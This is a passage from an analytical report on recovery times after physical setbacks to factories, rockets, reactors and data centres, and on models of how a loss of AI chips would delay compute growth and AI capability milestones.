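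Stein-Perlman gives several reasons to expect less than full catch-up. Developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one. AI products also bring in revenue, investors, staff and data, which speed up later work, and a pause reduces all of them. Fast progress after a pause also requires the restriction to end suddenly, so there is no jump if a government raises a limit on computing power a little each year.

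### Fields that grow several-fold a year

The firms in Barrot and Sauvagnat's sample grew by 10 percent a year on average. At that rate, a firm 3 percent below its expected sales is about four months behind. A field whose inputs grow fourfold a year would make up a 3 percent shortfall in about eight days. Because the seriousness of a percentage loss depends on the growth rate, estimates from disaster studies have to be converted into time before they are applied to AI.

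These findings are harder to apply to large losses. No disaster in the American sample affected more than about 22 percent of the country's employment, and most affected less than a tenth. A war or earthquake in Taiwan could remove most of the supply of a part that has no close substitute. The finding that disruptions to specialised suppliers do the most harm suggests that the effect would be severe but doesn't show how severe, so estimates of what lost chips would do to AI have to come from models.

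Time scales also differ. Japanese cities took 15 to 20 years to regain their places, while a field's inputs, growing fourfold a year, would increase about a thousandfold in five. In that time, new companies, designs and uses could replace those that existed before the damage, and there might be no earlier growth path to return to.

The expected path is uncertain when growth is this fast. Suppose one analyst thinks an AI developer's computing power would have grown fourfold a year without a disaster, and another thinks threefold. After two years, the first expects 16 times the starting level and the second expects 9 times. If the developer has reached 9 times, the first analyst will conclude that it is still 44% below the expected path, and the second that it has fully recovered.

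## What the pooled cases say about recovery time and its causes

The table gives the time to restart or, for accidents with a crew aboard, to the next crewed flight. Most cases have a dated restart, which makes it the best end point for comparing a chip factory with a rocket or a reactor. Full recovery is harder to date because few operators publish enough figures, and in a fast-growing field analysts can disagree about whether output has returned to trend.

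| Time to restart | Factories and data centres | Rockets | Reactors, research machines and weapons sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days (up to 15) | TSMC 2024 (hours), SK Hynix (3 days), Daejeon (days), UMC (6 days), Leuna's first raid (10 days), Intel (2 weeks) | Falcon 9 in 2026 (under a week) and 2024 (15 days) | None |
| Weeks to months | Renesas 2021 (29 days), Hüls (1 month), Western Digital (7 weeks), GlobalWafers (8 weeks), Renesas 2011 (82 days) | Soyuz 18a and MS-10 (under 2 months), Electron three times (2 to 3), Soyuz pad at Baikonur (4), Soyuz T-10a (4.4), Falcon 9 in 2016 (4.4) and 2015 (5.8), Starship (7), Alpha (about 11) | Chernobyl 1 (5 months), Chernobyl 2 (6) |
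| One to three years | None | New Shepard, Ariane 5, Vega-C, Antares, Ariane 5 ECA (15 to 26 months); Soyuz 1, Apollo 1, Soyuz 11, Columbia, Challenger (18 to 32) | Super-Kamiokande (13 months), Large Hadron Collider (14), Browns Ferry (18), Chernobyl 3 (19) |
| Longer | None | None | Fermi 1 (3.8 years), Sendai 1 (4.4), Three Mile Island 1 (6.5), Onagawa 2 (13.7), Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 (14.8) |
| Never | None | VLS-1 | Osirak, Syria's reactor, Arecibo |
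| Open case | Nobeoka (over 6 months), AWS Bahrain (over 7) | New Glenn (over 6 months) | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 (over 15 years) |

Fermi 1, an early reactor in Michigan, partly melted in October 1966 and restarted in July 1970, according to *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (Lochbaum, 2006), a Union of Concerned Scientists study of long reactor shutdowns. Firefly Aerospace's Alpha rocket failed in April 2025 and flew again in March 2026, The Space Review reported.

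Of the 53 cases, 26 restarted within a year. That share is a poor guide to setbacks in general, because 25 of the cases are rockets, whose recoveries are unusually easy to date from launch logs. The differences between types of program are more useful. Every factory and data centre with a dated restart was running again within three months, though often at a fraction of its capacity. No reactor or research machine took less than five months. Rockets took anywhere from under a week to almost three years.

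Restart time is a poor predictor of full recovery time. Full recovery took about three times as long as the restart at Naka in 2021, four times as long at Super-Kamiokande, seven times at Hüls and about 50 times at SK Hynix, which restarted part of its line in three days.

Much larger records from power companies show a similar pattern. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process*, analysed about 74,000 outages at four American utilities and grouped the ones that overlapped into events. The time to the first repair did not depend significantly on the number of outages in an event, and was typically about 100 minutes in events with ten or more. But the time from the first repair to the last grew more than in proportion to the number of outages.

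### Counting the open cases

Four of the 53 cases are open, meaning the program had not recovered when last checked. The standard way to include them is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It tracks the share of cases that have not yet recovered. At each recovery, the analyst multiplies that share by the fraction of unrecovered cases still in the calculation that did not recover at that moment. An open case stays in the calculation until the date it was last checked, then leaves without counting as a recovery.

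Five accidents that damaged launch pads make a small example.

| Months after the accident | Event | Programs waiting just before | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Soyuz flies from the repaired Baikonur pad | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 4.4 | Falcon 9 flies | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 6.3 | New Glenn last checked, still grounded | 3 | 60% |
| 7.0 | Starship flies | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
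| 23.7 | Antares flies | 1 | 0% |

The median recovery time, when the share first falls to half or less, is 7.0 months. It would be 5.7 months if New Glenn were left out, and 6.3 if New Glenn were treated as having flown on 5 December 2026. The mean, which equals the area under the curve, is 10.9 months, and the same two changes would lower it to 9.8 and 9.1 respectively.

Brazil's VLS-1 exploded on its pad and never flew again. Because its outcome is known, an analyst should count it as waiting forever, not as an open case. With VLS-1 included, the share still waiting is 44 percent after Starship's flight and 22 percent after Antares', where it stays. The median is still 7.0 months, but the mean is now infinite, so the median is the safer summary whenever owners may abandon a site.

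The method assumes that an open case has the same prospects of recovery as the others still waiting when observers last checked it. That would be wrong if, for example, reporters stopped following a factory because its owner had quietly given up on it. The result is also very rough because it rests on only five accidents, and Starship's flight alone moved the share by 30 points.

### Why a few recoveries take so long

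Lochbaum lists 51 shutdowns of American reactors that lasted at least a year. Among the 39 that began before 1994, the median length is 1.5 years, but a few very long shutdowns raise the mean to 2.7 years. Browns Ferry 1 alone adds half a year to the mean. It had been shut for 21 years when Lochbaum wrote, and it restarted the next year.

Statisticians call such a distribution skewed. A repair can't take less than no time, but there is almost no limit to how long it can take. Causes of delay can also multiply each other. If the damage is twice as bad and only half the usual crew is available, the repair takes about four times as long. When many independent factors multiply this way, the durations tend towards a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

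Recovery times are skewed partly because one slow step can delay the whole recovery. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022), a paper on networks of dependent tasks, shows that when individual delays are occasionally very large, the delay to the whole project is close to the largest single delay, not the sum of all delays. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) reports that task delays in construction projects fit a lognormal distribution. If a repair has ten tasks, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious delay, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will hold up the rest. New setbacks can also prolong a recovery. Firefly lost an Alpha booster in a ground test five months after its launch failure, which delayed the next flight further.

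For an illustration, suppose that recovery times are lognormal with a median m of 6 months and a standard deviation σ of 1.2 for their logarithms. About two-thirds of recoveries then take between 1.8 and 20 months. The mean and the chance of exceeding a time t are

$$\text{mean} = m\,e^{\sigma^2/2} = 6 \times e^{0.72} \approx 12.3 \text{ months}$$

$$P(T > t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

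where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For t = 24 months, ln(4)/1.2 is 1.16, and the chance is about 12 percent. The typical recovery therefore takes half a year, the average one takes a year, and one in eight takes more than two years.

With this shape, a program that has already been down for a long time should expect a longer further wait.

| Months already down | Share of programs that reach this point | Median further wait |
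|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 50% | 7.5 months |
| 12 | 28% | 9.8 months |
| 24 | 12% | 14.0 months |

The easy cases recover early, so most of the damaged sites still waiting after two years had a serious problem from the start. Sites do not get worse as they wait. Ahmad and Dobson found something similar in individual power cuts, where crews completed repairs faster at the beginning than at the end, probably because they did the easy ones first.

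The American reactors fit this pattern. Those that had been shut for one year stayed shut for a median of another half a year. After two years, the median further wait was 0.8 years, and after three years it was 3.6 years. But only seven shutdowns lasted three years, and four of them were at plants owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority.

Specific knowledge about a case should override the general pattern. At 6.3 months after New Glenn's setback, the median further wait in the lognormal example would be 7.6 months. But Blue Origin had already rebuilt its tower by then, so the company's own January target is a better guide.

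The skew is more certain than the lognormal fit. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) found that a lognormal described repair times on high-voltage grids, including some extremely late final repairs. On local grids, Ahmad and Dobson found that it described the total length of events of a given size but fitted the timing of individual repairs badly. When they pooled events of all sizes, the chance of an event lasting longer than a given time fell only three- to fourfold each time that duration doubled. In the lognormal example, the chance falls threefold between two years and four.

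### Which causes have good support

Nobody can run an experiment on these causes, so the best available test is to compare cases that differ mainly in one respect.

| Possible cause of delay | Clearest pair | Recovery times | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the slowest part | Antares needed new engines, Falcon 9 in 2016 a new loading procedure | 23.7 and 4.4 months | Strong in several fields |
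| No spare site | New Glenn had one pad, Falcon 9 in 2016 had another | Over 6 and 4.4 months | Strong for programs, not for sites |
| Official permission | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and Sendai 1, both undamaged | 178 and 53 months | Strong for reactors |
| Deaths | The Soyuz 11 crew died, the MS-10 crew survived | 27.0 and 1.7 months | Strong for crewed spaceflight |
| Repeated attack | The Allies bombed Leuna many times, Hüls once | No full recovery, 7 months to full recovery | A few wartime cases |
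| Unknown cause | Falcon 9 in 2016 and in 2024 | 4.4 and 0.5 months | One or two pairs |
| Little money or urgency | Arecibo and the Large Hadron Collider | Never, 14 months | Plausible but hard to isolate |
| Loss of skilled staff | Syria and Iraq after Israeli raids | No known new program, new program in 3 months | One pair |

The widest range of cases supports slow equipment delivery as a cause of long recoveries. Chip factories, gas plants, particle detectors and rockets have all waited for equipment that only a few suppliers make. Programs can avoid much of the wait by keeping spares, as CERN did with 37 magnets.

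A spare site protects the program but may slow repairs at the damaged site. SpaceX waited five months before rebuilding, whereas Blue Origin began on 16 June, 19 days after its explosion, according to The News International's *Blue Origin to rebuild launch pad after recent explosion* (2026). Blue Origin was in a hurry because it had only one pad, so urgency is hard to separate from other causes.

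Lochbaum's list also suggests that the need for regulatory approval can lengthen recovery. Ten of the 39 shutdowns before 1994 were to repair or replace a major component, such as a steam generator. They had a median length of 1.2 years, and none exceeded 1.8 years. Another 25 were to restore safety after many smaller faults had accumulated. Their median was 2.1 years, and several lasted more than six. Replacing a steam generator is a well-defined job, but an owner with hundreds of faults also has to convince the regulator that it has found them all. Some of the extra time went to repairs, and the figures don't separate that from time spent getting approval. Lochbaum compiled the list to criticise the regulator, but the shutdown dates are easy to check.

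Approval matters much less for rockets. After a Falcon 9 leaked oxygen on 11 July 2024, the FAA cleared the rocket to fly on 25 July, according to *When will SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket return to flight*, and Falcon 9 flights resumed two days later.

Of the eight accidents in crewed spaceflight, the five fatal ones had the five longest gaps. If deaths made no difference, the chance of this would be only 1 in 56. But fatal accidents also tended to expose flaws in the spacecraft that required larger repairs. The pattern does not hold outside crewed spaceflight. The explosion at Intel's Israeli factory killed people, but the factory closed for only two weeks.

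Repeated attacks mainly prevent full recovery, as they did at Leuna. The threat of more attacks may also have discouraged repair in the Gulf, though AWS has not said how much this affected its decisions.

The evidence for the remaining causes comes from weak comparisons. SpaceX's grounding was shorter in 2024 than in 2016, but a quick diagnosis may explain only part of the difference, because by 2024 the company had far more flight data and the fault was smaller. A diagnosis is not always enough to end a grounding, since New Glenn was still grounded four months after Blue Origin announced the cause. Arecibo was old as well as short of money, and Syria may have depended on North Korean help.

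### Time to recover in supply chains

Manufacturers ask suppliers for a similar figure, called time to recover. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the time a supplier's site needs to return to full function, which corresponds to full recovery rather than restart. According to SCDigest, production can also recover at another site, so if a second shift at another plant can make up the volume within a few weeks, the time to recover is those few weeks. After the disasters of 2011, Toyota set out to cut the figure to two weeks throughout its supply chain.

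Simchi-Levi and colleagues modeled Ford's supply chain. Their model removes one site at a time for as long as that site would need to recover, then calculates how Ford could limit its losses by moving stock, switching suppliers or idling plants. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 caused no loss when removed and 408 caused very high losses. The size of the loss was unrelated to how much Ford spent at the site. One of the high-risk parts was a cheap sensor that Ford's buyers had given little attention.

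Suppliers may be too optimistic about their own recovery, so the researchers also calculated a time to survive, which is how long Ford could go without a site before losing output. If Ford could last 3 weeks without a part and the supplier promised to recover in 8, the expected loss would be 5 weeks of output. If recovery actually took 12 weeks, the loss would be 9 weeks, so a 50 percent overrun would raise the loss by 80 percent. For many suppliers, the time to survive was less than a week.

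These measures have had at least one public test. In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague used them to predict that the pandemic would force thousands of companies in the United States and Europe to slow or close their factories by mid-March. News reports in the week of 16 March described widespread shutdowns, according to Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026). The test concerned when stocks would run out, not how long recovery would take.

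Actual recovery times are harder to collect because, as Jain, Girotra and Netessine (2016) note in *Recovering from Supply Interruptions*, companies seldom announce that supplies are back to normal and journalists rarely cover it. They instead used shipping records from 2006 to 2011 to estimate how fast American companies' imports returned to their expected level. A one-standard-deviation decrease in how widely companies spread their orders among suppliers was associated with a 16 percent faster recovery, and a one-standard-deviation increase in their use of long-term supplier relationships was associated with a 20 percent faster one.

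That result seems to conflict with the value of a spare site. After a fire at a Philips chip plant in New Mexico in 2000, the phone maker Nokia recovered quickly because it had other suppliers, while its rival Ericsson did not. But a company that splits its orders among many suppliers is a small customer to each, and may have to wait behind larger ones when supplies are short. When a fire in 1997 stopped Aisin from making brake valves for Toyota, Aisin and Toyota's other suppliers worked together to keep the valves coming. Jain and colleagues measured ordinary import patterns, so their averages may not apply to the loss of the only plant that can make a part.

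### Announced dates and actual ones

Operators' forecasts have ranged from accurate to useless.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Naka 2021, restart | Within a month | Day 29 |
| Naka 2021, full capacity | End of May (day 73) | Day 97 |
| Naka 2011, restart | July (day 112 or later) | Day 82 |
| New Glenn, return to flight | By the end of 2026 (day 217) | Target now January 2027 |
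| Three Mile Island 1, end of hearings | 4 to 6 months | 55 months until the vote |
| AWS in the UAE, recovery | Hours | Not recovered after 9 months |

Renesas also expected to miss its 100-day forecast for shipments by about 20 days. At the start of June, with the last machine already delivered, the company predicted full capacity by mid-June (Reuters, *Japan's Renesas sees fire-damaged chip plant back to full capacity by mid-June*), but it still missed that date by more than a week.

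Blue Origin will probably miss its date by weeks, but the Gulf forecasts were completely wrong. Cabral (2026) reported in September, in *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out*, that AWS's Bahrain network and one of its three UAE zones were beyond repair. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) limits the loss to data and resources that customers kept only in that zone or only in Bahrain. AWS could still reopen the sites with new equipment.

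Operators forecast recovery time better when they had inspected the damage and controlled most of the work. The worst forecasts were made before inspection or depended on what courts and an enemy would do.

Psychologists call the habit of underestimating how long one's own tasks will take the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. The true average was higher still, because the calculation left out four open cases, students who had not finished two semesters later. The predictions were still informative, since students who predicted longer times generally took longer.

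Buehler and colleagues also found that the students' optimism disappeared when they had to connect their predictions with their past experience. In another experiment, people who predicted when someone else would finish tended to overestimate the time needed. Outsiders' forecasts of how long the Falcon 9 and New Glenn groundings would last seem mostly to have erred in the same direction.

In reference class forecasting, a planner measures how far similar finished projects overran and lengthens the new estimate to match. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the method and cites research that found average time overruns of 23 percent for transport projects, 45 percent for dams and 74 percent for hydroelectric plants. If repairs overran by similar amounts, an operator's six-month forecast would become about seven and a half to ten and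 a half months.

Most of the tests Cantarelli and colleagues describe concern costs, and the method usually beat conventional estimates, though its advantage can be uneven. In *Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency* (2026), which covers 33 infrastructure projects, the method had much smaller average errors than a rival method but was more accurate on only 18 projects. Critics argue that overruns come as much from complexity and ordinary error as from optimism, and that increasing an estimate doesn't explain why projects run late.

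The main difficulty in forecasting recovery from a physical setback is choosing which past cases to compare it with. In June 2026, a forecaster could have estimated New Glenn's recovery time from the median for uncrewed rocket failures (5.1 months), for the same list without Falcon 9 and Electron (23.5 months), or for the four other accidents that damaged launch pads (5.7 months). If New Glenn flies in January, its recovery will have taken seven to eight months.

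## Models of how a loss of chips would delay AI progress

No AI developer has yet lost a large share of its chips, so estimates of the delay have to come from models. The first step is to calculate how far a loss would put computing power behind schedule, which is mostly arithmetic. The second is to estimate how much that shortfall would slow AI progress, which researchers disagree about.

### Installed compute and new supply

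A strike on a data centre destroys chips that are already running, whereas a fab stoppage cuts only the supply of new ones. Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The running stock had tripled during the year, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the running stock to 36 to 48 million by the end of the year.

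Some chips that have been sold are not yet running because installation takes roughly three to six months. If every fab had stopped at the end of 2025, data centres could still have installed another 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents. This lag delays the effect of a fab stoppage on AI developers, and also makes the effect continue after the fab restarts.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that installed compute doubles every 10 months. Set it at 1 on the day of the setback, so that the planned level after t months is 2^(t/10). The delay is the time by which actual compute trails the plan:

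$$\text{lag} = 10 \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{planned compute}}{\text{actual compute}}\right) \text{ months}$$

If an attack destroys 20 percent of installed compute, 0.8 is left. The lag is 10 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 3.2 months.

A fab stoppage takes longer to have an effect. Suppose one cuts the supply of new chips by 60 percent for a year. If installed compute normally doubles every 10 months, it would have grown from 1 to 2.30 that year, an addition of 1.30. Only 40 percent of that addition arrives, or 0.52, so installed compute reaches 1.52. The lag is 10 × log₂(2.30/1.52), or about 6 months.

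What happens in the second year depends on how new supply recovers.

| | Original plan | Supply returns to its planned schedule | Growth resumes at its old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute, month 12 | 2.30 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Chips added, months 12 to 24 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 1.97 |
| Installed compute, month 24 | 5.28 | 4.50 | 3.49 |
| Lag at month 24 | None | 2.3 months | 6 months |

If supply returns to its planned schedule, the missing 0.78 of chips is never made up, but it matters less as the total grows. Supply can return to schedule only if chipmakers kept expanding on time throughout the stoppage. If growth instead resumes at its old rate, new supply in the second year is still a third below plan and the lag stays at 6 months. This could happen if the few companies that make chipmaking tools had to replace ruined machines before they could equip new fabs. Neither case involves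 overhang, since developers use every chip they receive.

If chip deliveries continue on schedule after an attack destroys chips, the lag shrinks from 3.2 months to 1.3 months after a year.

These results don't depend much on the assumed growth rate. If installed compute triples every year, as it did in 2025, the year-long cut delays progress by 5.6 months instead of 6, and the attack delays it by 2.4 months instead of 3.2. The depth and length of the cut matter more. With no new chips for a year, the delay is 12 months at any growth rate.

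### Who goes short

The lag for the whole field can be very different from the lag for one developer. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In a shortage, they could try to buy a larger share. If the leading developers started with 20 percent in the example above, they would need 30 percent by month 12 to stay on plan through the year-long cut. Everyone else would then have 42 percent less compute than planned.

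Developers were already competing for chips in 2026, even without a disaster. By May, rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year, and Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre built by its rival xAI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* notes that demand for running AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 percent of its revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). That included $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost far more than long contracts for the same computing power. A company spending that much of its revenue on compute has limited room to outbid others after a setback, though its competitors might have less.

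Losing a single site could hurt one developer badly but barely affect the field. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 3 or 4 percent of the world's running compute but about two-fifths of Anthropic's. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) found that the company's compute spending was growing fourfold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, losing the campus would have put Anthropic about four months behind, unless it could rent replacements.

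A developer short of chips can also move them between uses, mainly serving customers, running research experiments and training the models it will release. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

Suppose a developer uses 30 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers, 60 to run experiments and 10 to train its next model, then loses 20 units. It can protect research by cutting customer service capacity by two-thirds, but it would lose much of the revenue that pays for chips. Or it can protect customers and the next model by cutting experiments by a third. The developer may be unable to move some capacity because cloud companies use it to sell the developer's models themselves. Epoch AI estimated that this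 capacity made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

Predicting which of these a developer would choose is mostly guesswork. The expensive short-term contracts suggest that in 2026 Anthropic preferred to pay more rather than cut either use. The company has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that developers publish how they allocate compute.

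### From chips to task lengths

To estimate how much a lag in compute would delay AI progress, a modeller needs a measure of progress. One popular measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works on it.

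Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, linked this measure to compute with two equations:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute that trains the model. A is the quality of the algorithms, and doubling it lets the same chips do the work of twice as many. F is the function that converts compute, adjusted for algorithm quality, into a time horizon. In the second equation, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

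Dividing the second equation by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If experiments grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, this ratio rises and algorithms improve faster, which makes further ideas harder to find and pulls the ratio back down. The ratio therefore settles at a constant value, and A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Substituting this into the first equation, and assuming that training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, gives

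$$\text{growth of } Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of research compute}$$

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. From 2019 to 2025, both time horizons and compute grew at roughly constant rates. This implies that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

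Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Models within each family use the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute, so A stays fixed while C changes. If γ is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes, should show a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points gave an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The R-squared rose to 0.949 after the researchers adjusted for models that had too little training data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling the training compute made the time horizon about 37 percent longer.

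The fit is good, but it covers only two model families, and the line flattened somewhat among the largest models. It also tests only the first equation; the second, in which algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, is an assumption.

The forecast then used OpenAI's spending plan up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. In that plan, growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50 percent success rate on one-month tasks in 2029 if compute kept growing at its earlier pace, but in 2033 under the plan. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

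These delays are for a gradual slowdown, so they are poor estimates of the delay from a sudden loss of chips. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months until compute growth halves, and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone one doubling past the slowdown arrives 7 months late, and one four doublings past it arrives 28 months late. If a single loss of chips is followed by growth at the old rate, every later milestone is delayed by about the same amount.

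The same equations can be applied to that second case, in which a developer loses 20 percent of its compute and stays 3.2 months behind, though Whitfill and colleagues did not do so. The loss leaves the developer's algorithms intact, and training compute accounts for roughly half the growth in time horizons if λ/β is about 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that the paper uses. The next model would therefore be only about 1.7 months behind schedule at first. Running fewer experiments would then slow the developer's algorithmic progress, and the lag would approach the full 3.2 months. Estimates made soon after the loss would understate the eventual delay.

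The model has two main weaknesses. First, it treats compute as the only input to research, which rules out AI systems speeding up their own development without more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. Second, γ may fall as models grow, and allowing for this lengthened the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

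### The forecast against task lengths in 2026

AI improved faster in 2026 than the forecast assumed. METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If time horizons doubled every seven months, the pace Whitfill and colleagues took from METR's earlier work, they would reach 16 hours in spring 2027. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its list in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which suggests the model had reached roughly that range almost a year early.

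The assumption of steady growth had stopped being true before the paper appeared. Epoch AI found that METR's trend sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, around the time developers began relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. By November 2026 the time horizon was doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

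If AI could complete 16-hour tasks in May 2026 and kept improving at the same pace, it would be able to complete tasks that take a month of work, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. OpenAI's compute growth was not due to slow until about 2028, so the slowdown would not delay this milestone. Likewise, a loss of chips delays only the milestones that come after the loss.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every four months, an error that large shifts the date at which a given horizon is reached by about five months. Delay estimates depend on the doubling time, which is the more robust of the two numbers.

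A more serious problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. With a constant γ, the two steps count as equally hard.

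METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on the work that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the current pace. If the same gap applied at a 50 percent success rate, AI would not be able to do one-month tasks in real research until early 2029, after OpenAI's planned slowdown had begun. Naam also found that the gap was growing, which would delay that date further.

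### How far compute limits research

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The strongest may have used more.

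A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small compared with the compute large AI developers have. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. At a quarter of that speed, the run would take about 78,000 H100s 30 days, which is less than a tenth of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A developer that lost half its chips could therefore still train such a model on time, but the loss would set back the experiments that produce better algorithms for later models.

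Kaplan's two statements are therefore compatible with Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, in which experiments drive the algorithms. They are equally compatible with a model in which researchers' ideas matter as much as chips, and the dispute is over how much each contributes.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

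$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

In this model, labour includes both people and AI. Halving compute alone would slow progress by 27 percent, and a developer would need about 1.8 times as much labour to make up for it. Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed 80 percent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have expanded its research compute as AI made its staff more productive. Counting that expansion cuts AI's share to less than half. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

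Some improvements may also work only at large scale. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could rapidly improve itself, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a training run 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer with fewer chips would lose some of that benefit, but the effect of a moderate loss is small. If the benefit rises evenly between those two points on a logarithmic scale, a run 20 percent smaller loses about 2.5 percent of it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also expects the effect to be small, though he is asking whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips.

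A chip shortage may slow improvements in data less than improvements in algorithms, because collecting and filtering text probably needs fewer chips than testing new designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of publicly known methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. But even the largest of these runs was ten million times smaller than a run of 10²⁶ operations, and the experiments did not cover reinforcement learning, which uses a great deal of compute.

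Under Tadepalli's formula, the delay from the year-long cut in new supply depends heavily on whether humans or AI agents do the research. Suppose that software would otherwise have improved at a steady pace and that a developer's compute falls behind at the same rate as the field's. By month 12 the developer has 34 percent less compute than planned. If human researchers do the work and their number stays as planned, software progress is 17 percent slower than planned at that point, and the developer has lost about one month of progress over the year. If AI agents do the work, the developer loses more than two months, because the agents run on the same chips and the shortage cuts labour as well as experiments. A loss of chips should therefore do more damage as AI takes over more of the research.

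## How forecasts of AI timelines count sudden shocks

Models of a chip shortage assume a loss has already happened. Anyone forecasting when AI will reach a milestone must also estimate how likely such a loss is, or state that the forecast excludes it.

### Forecasts with and without disruption

A conditional forecast gives a date under some assumption, such as that no war or new law delays progress. An unconditional forecast accounts for everything that might happen, including wars. The two can differ by years without either being wrong. A government that wants to be ready in time may care more about the conditional date, while someone betting on the outcome needs the unconditional one.

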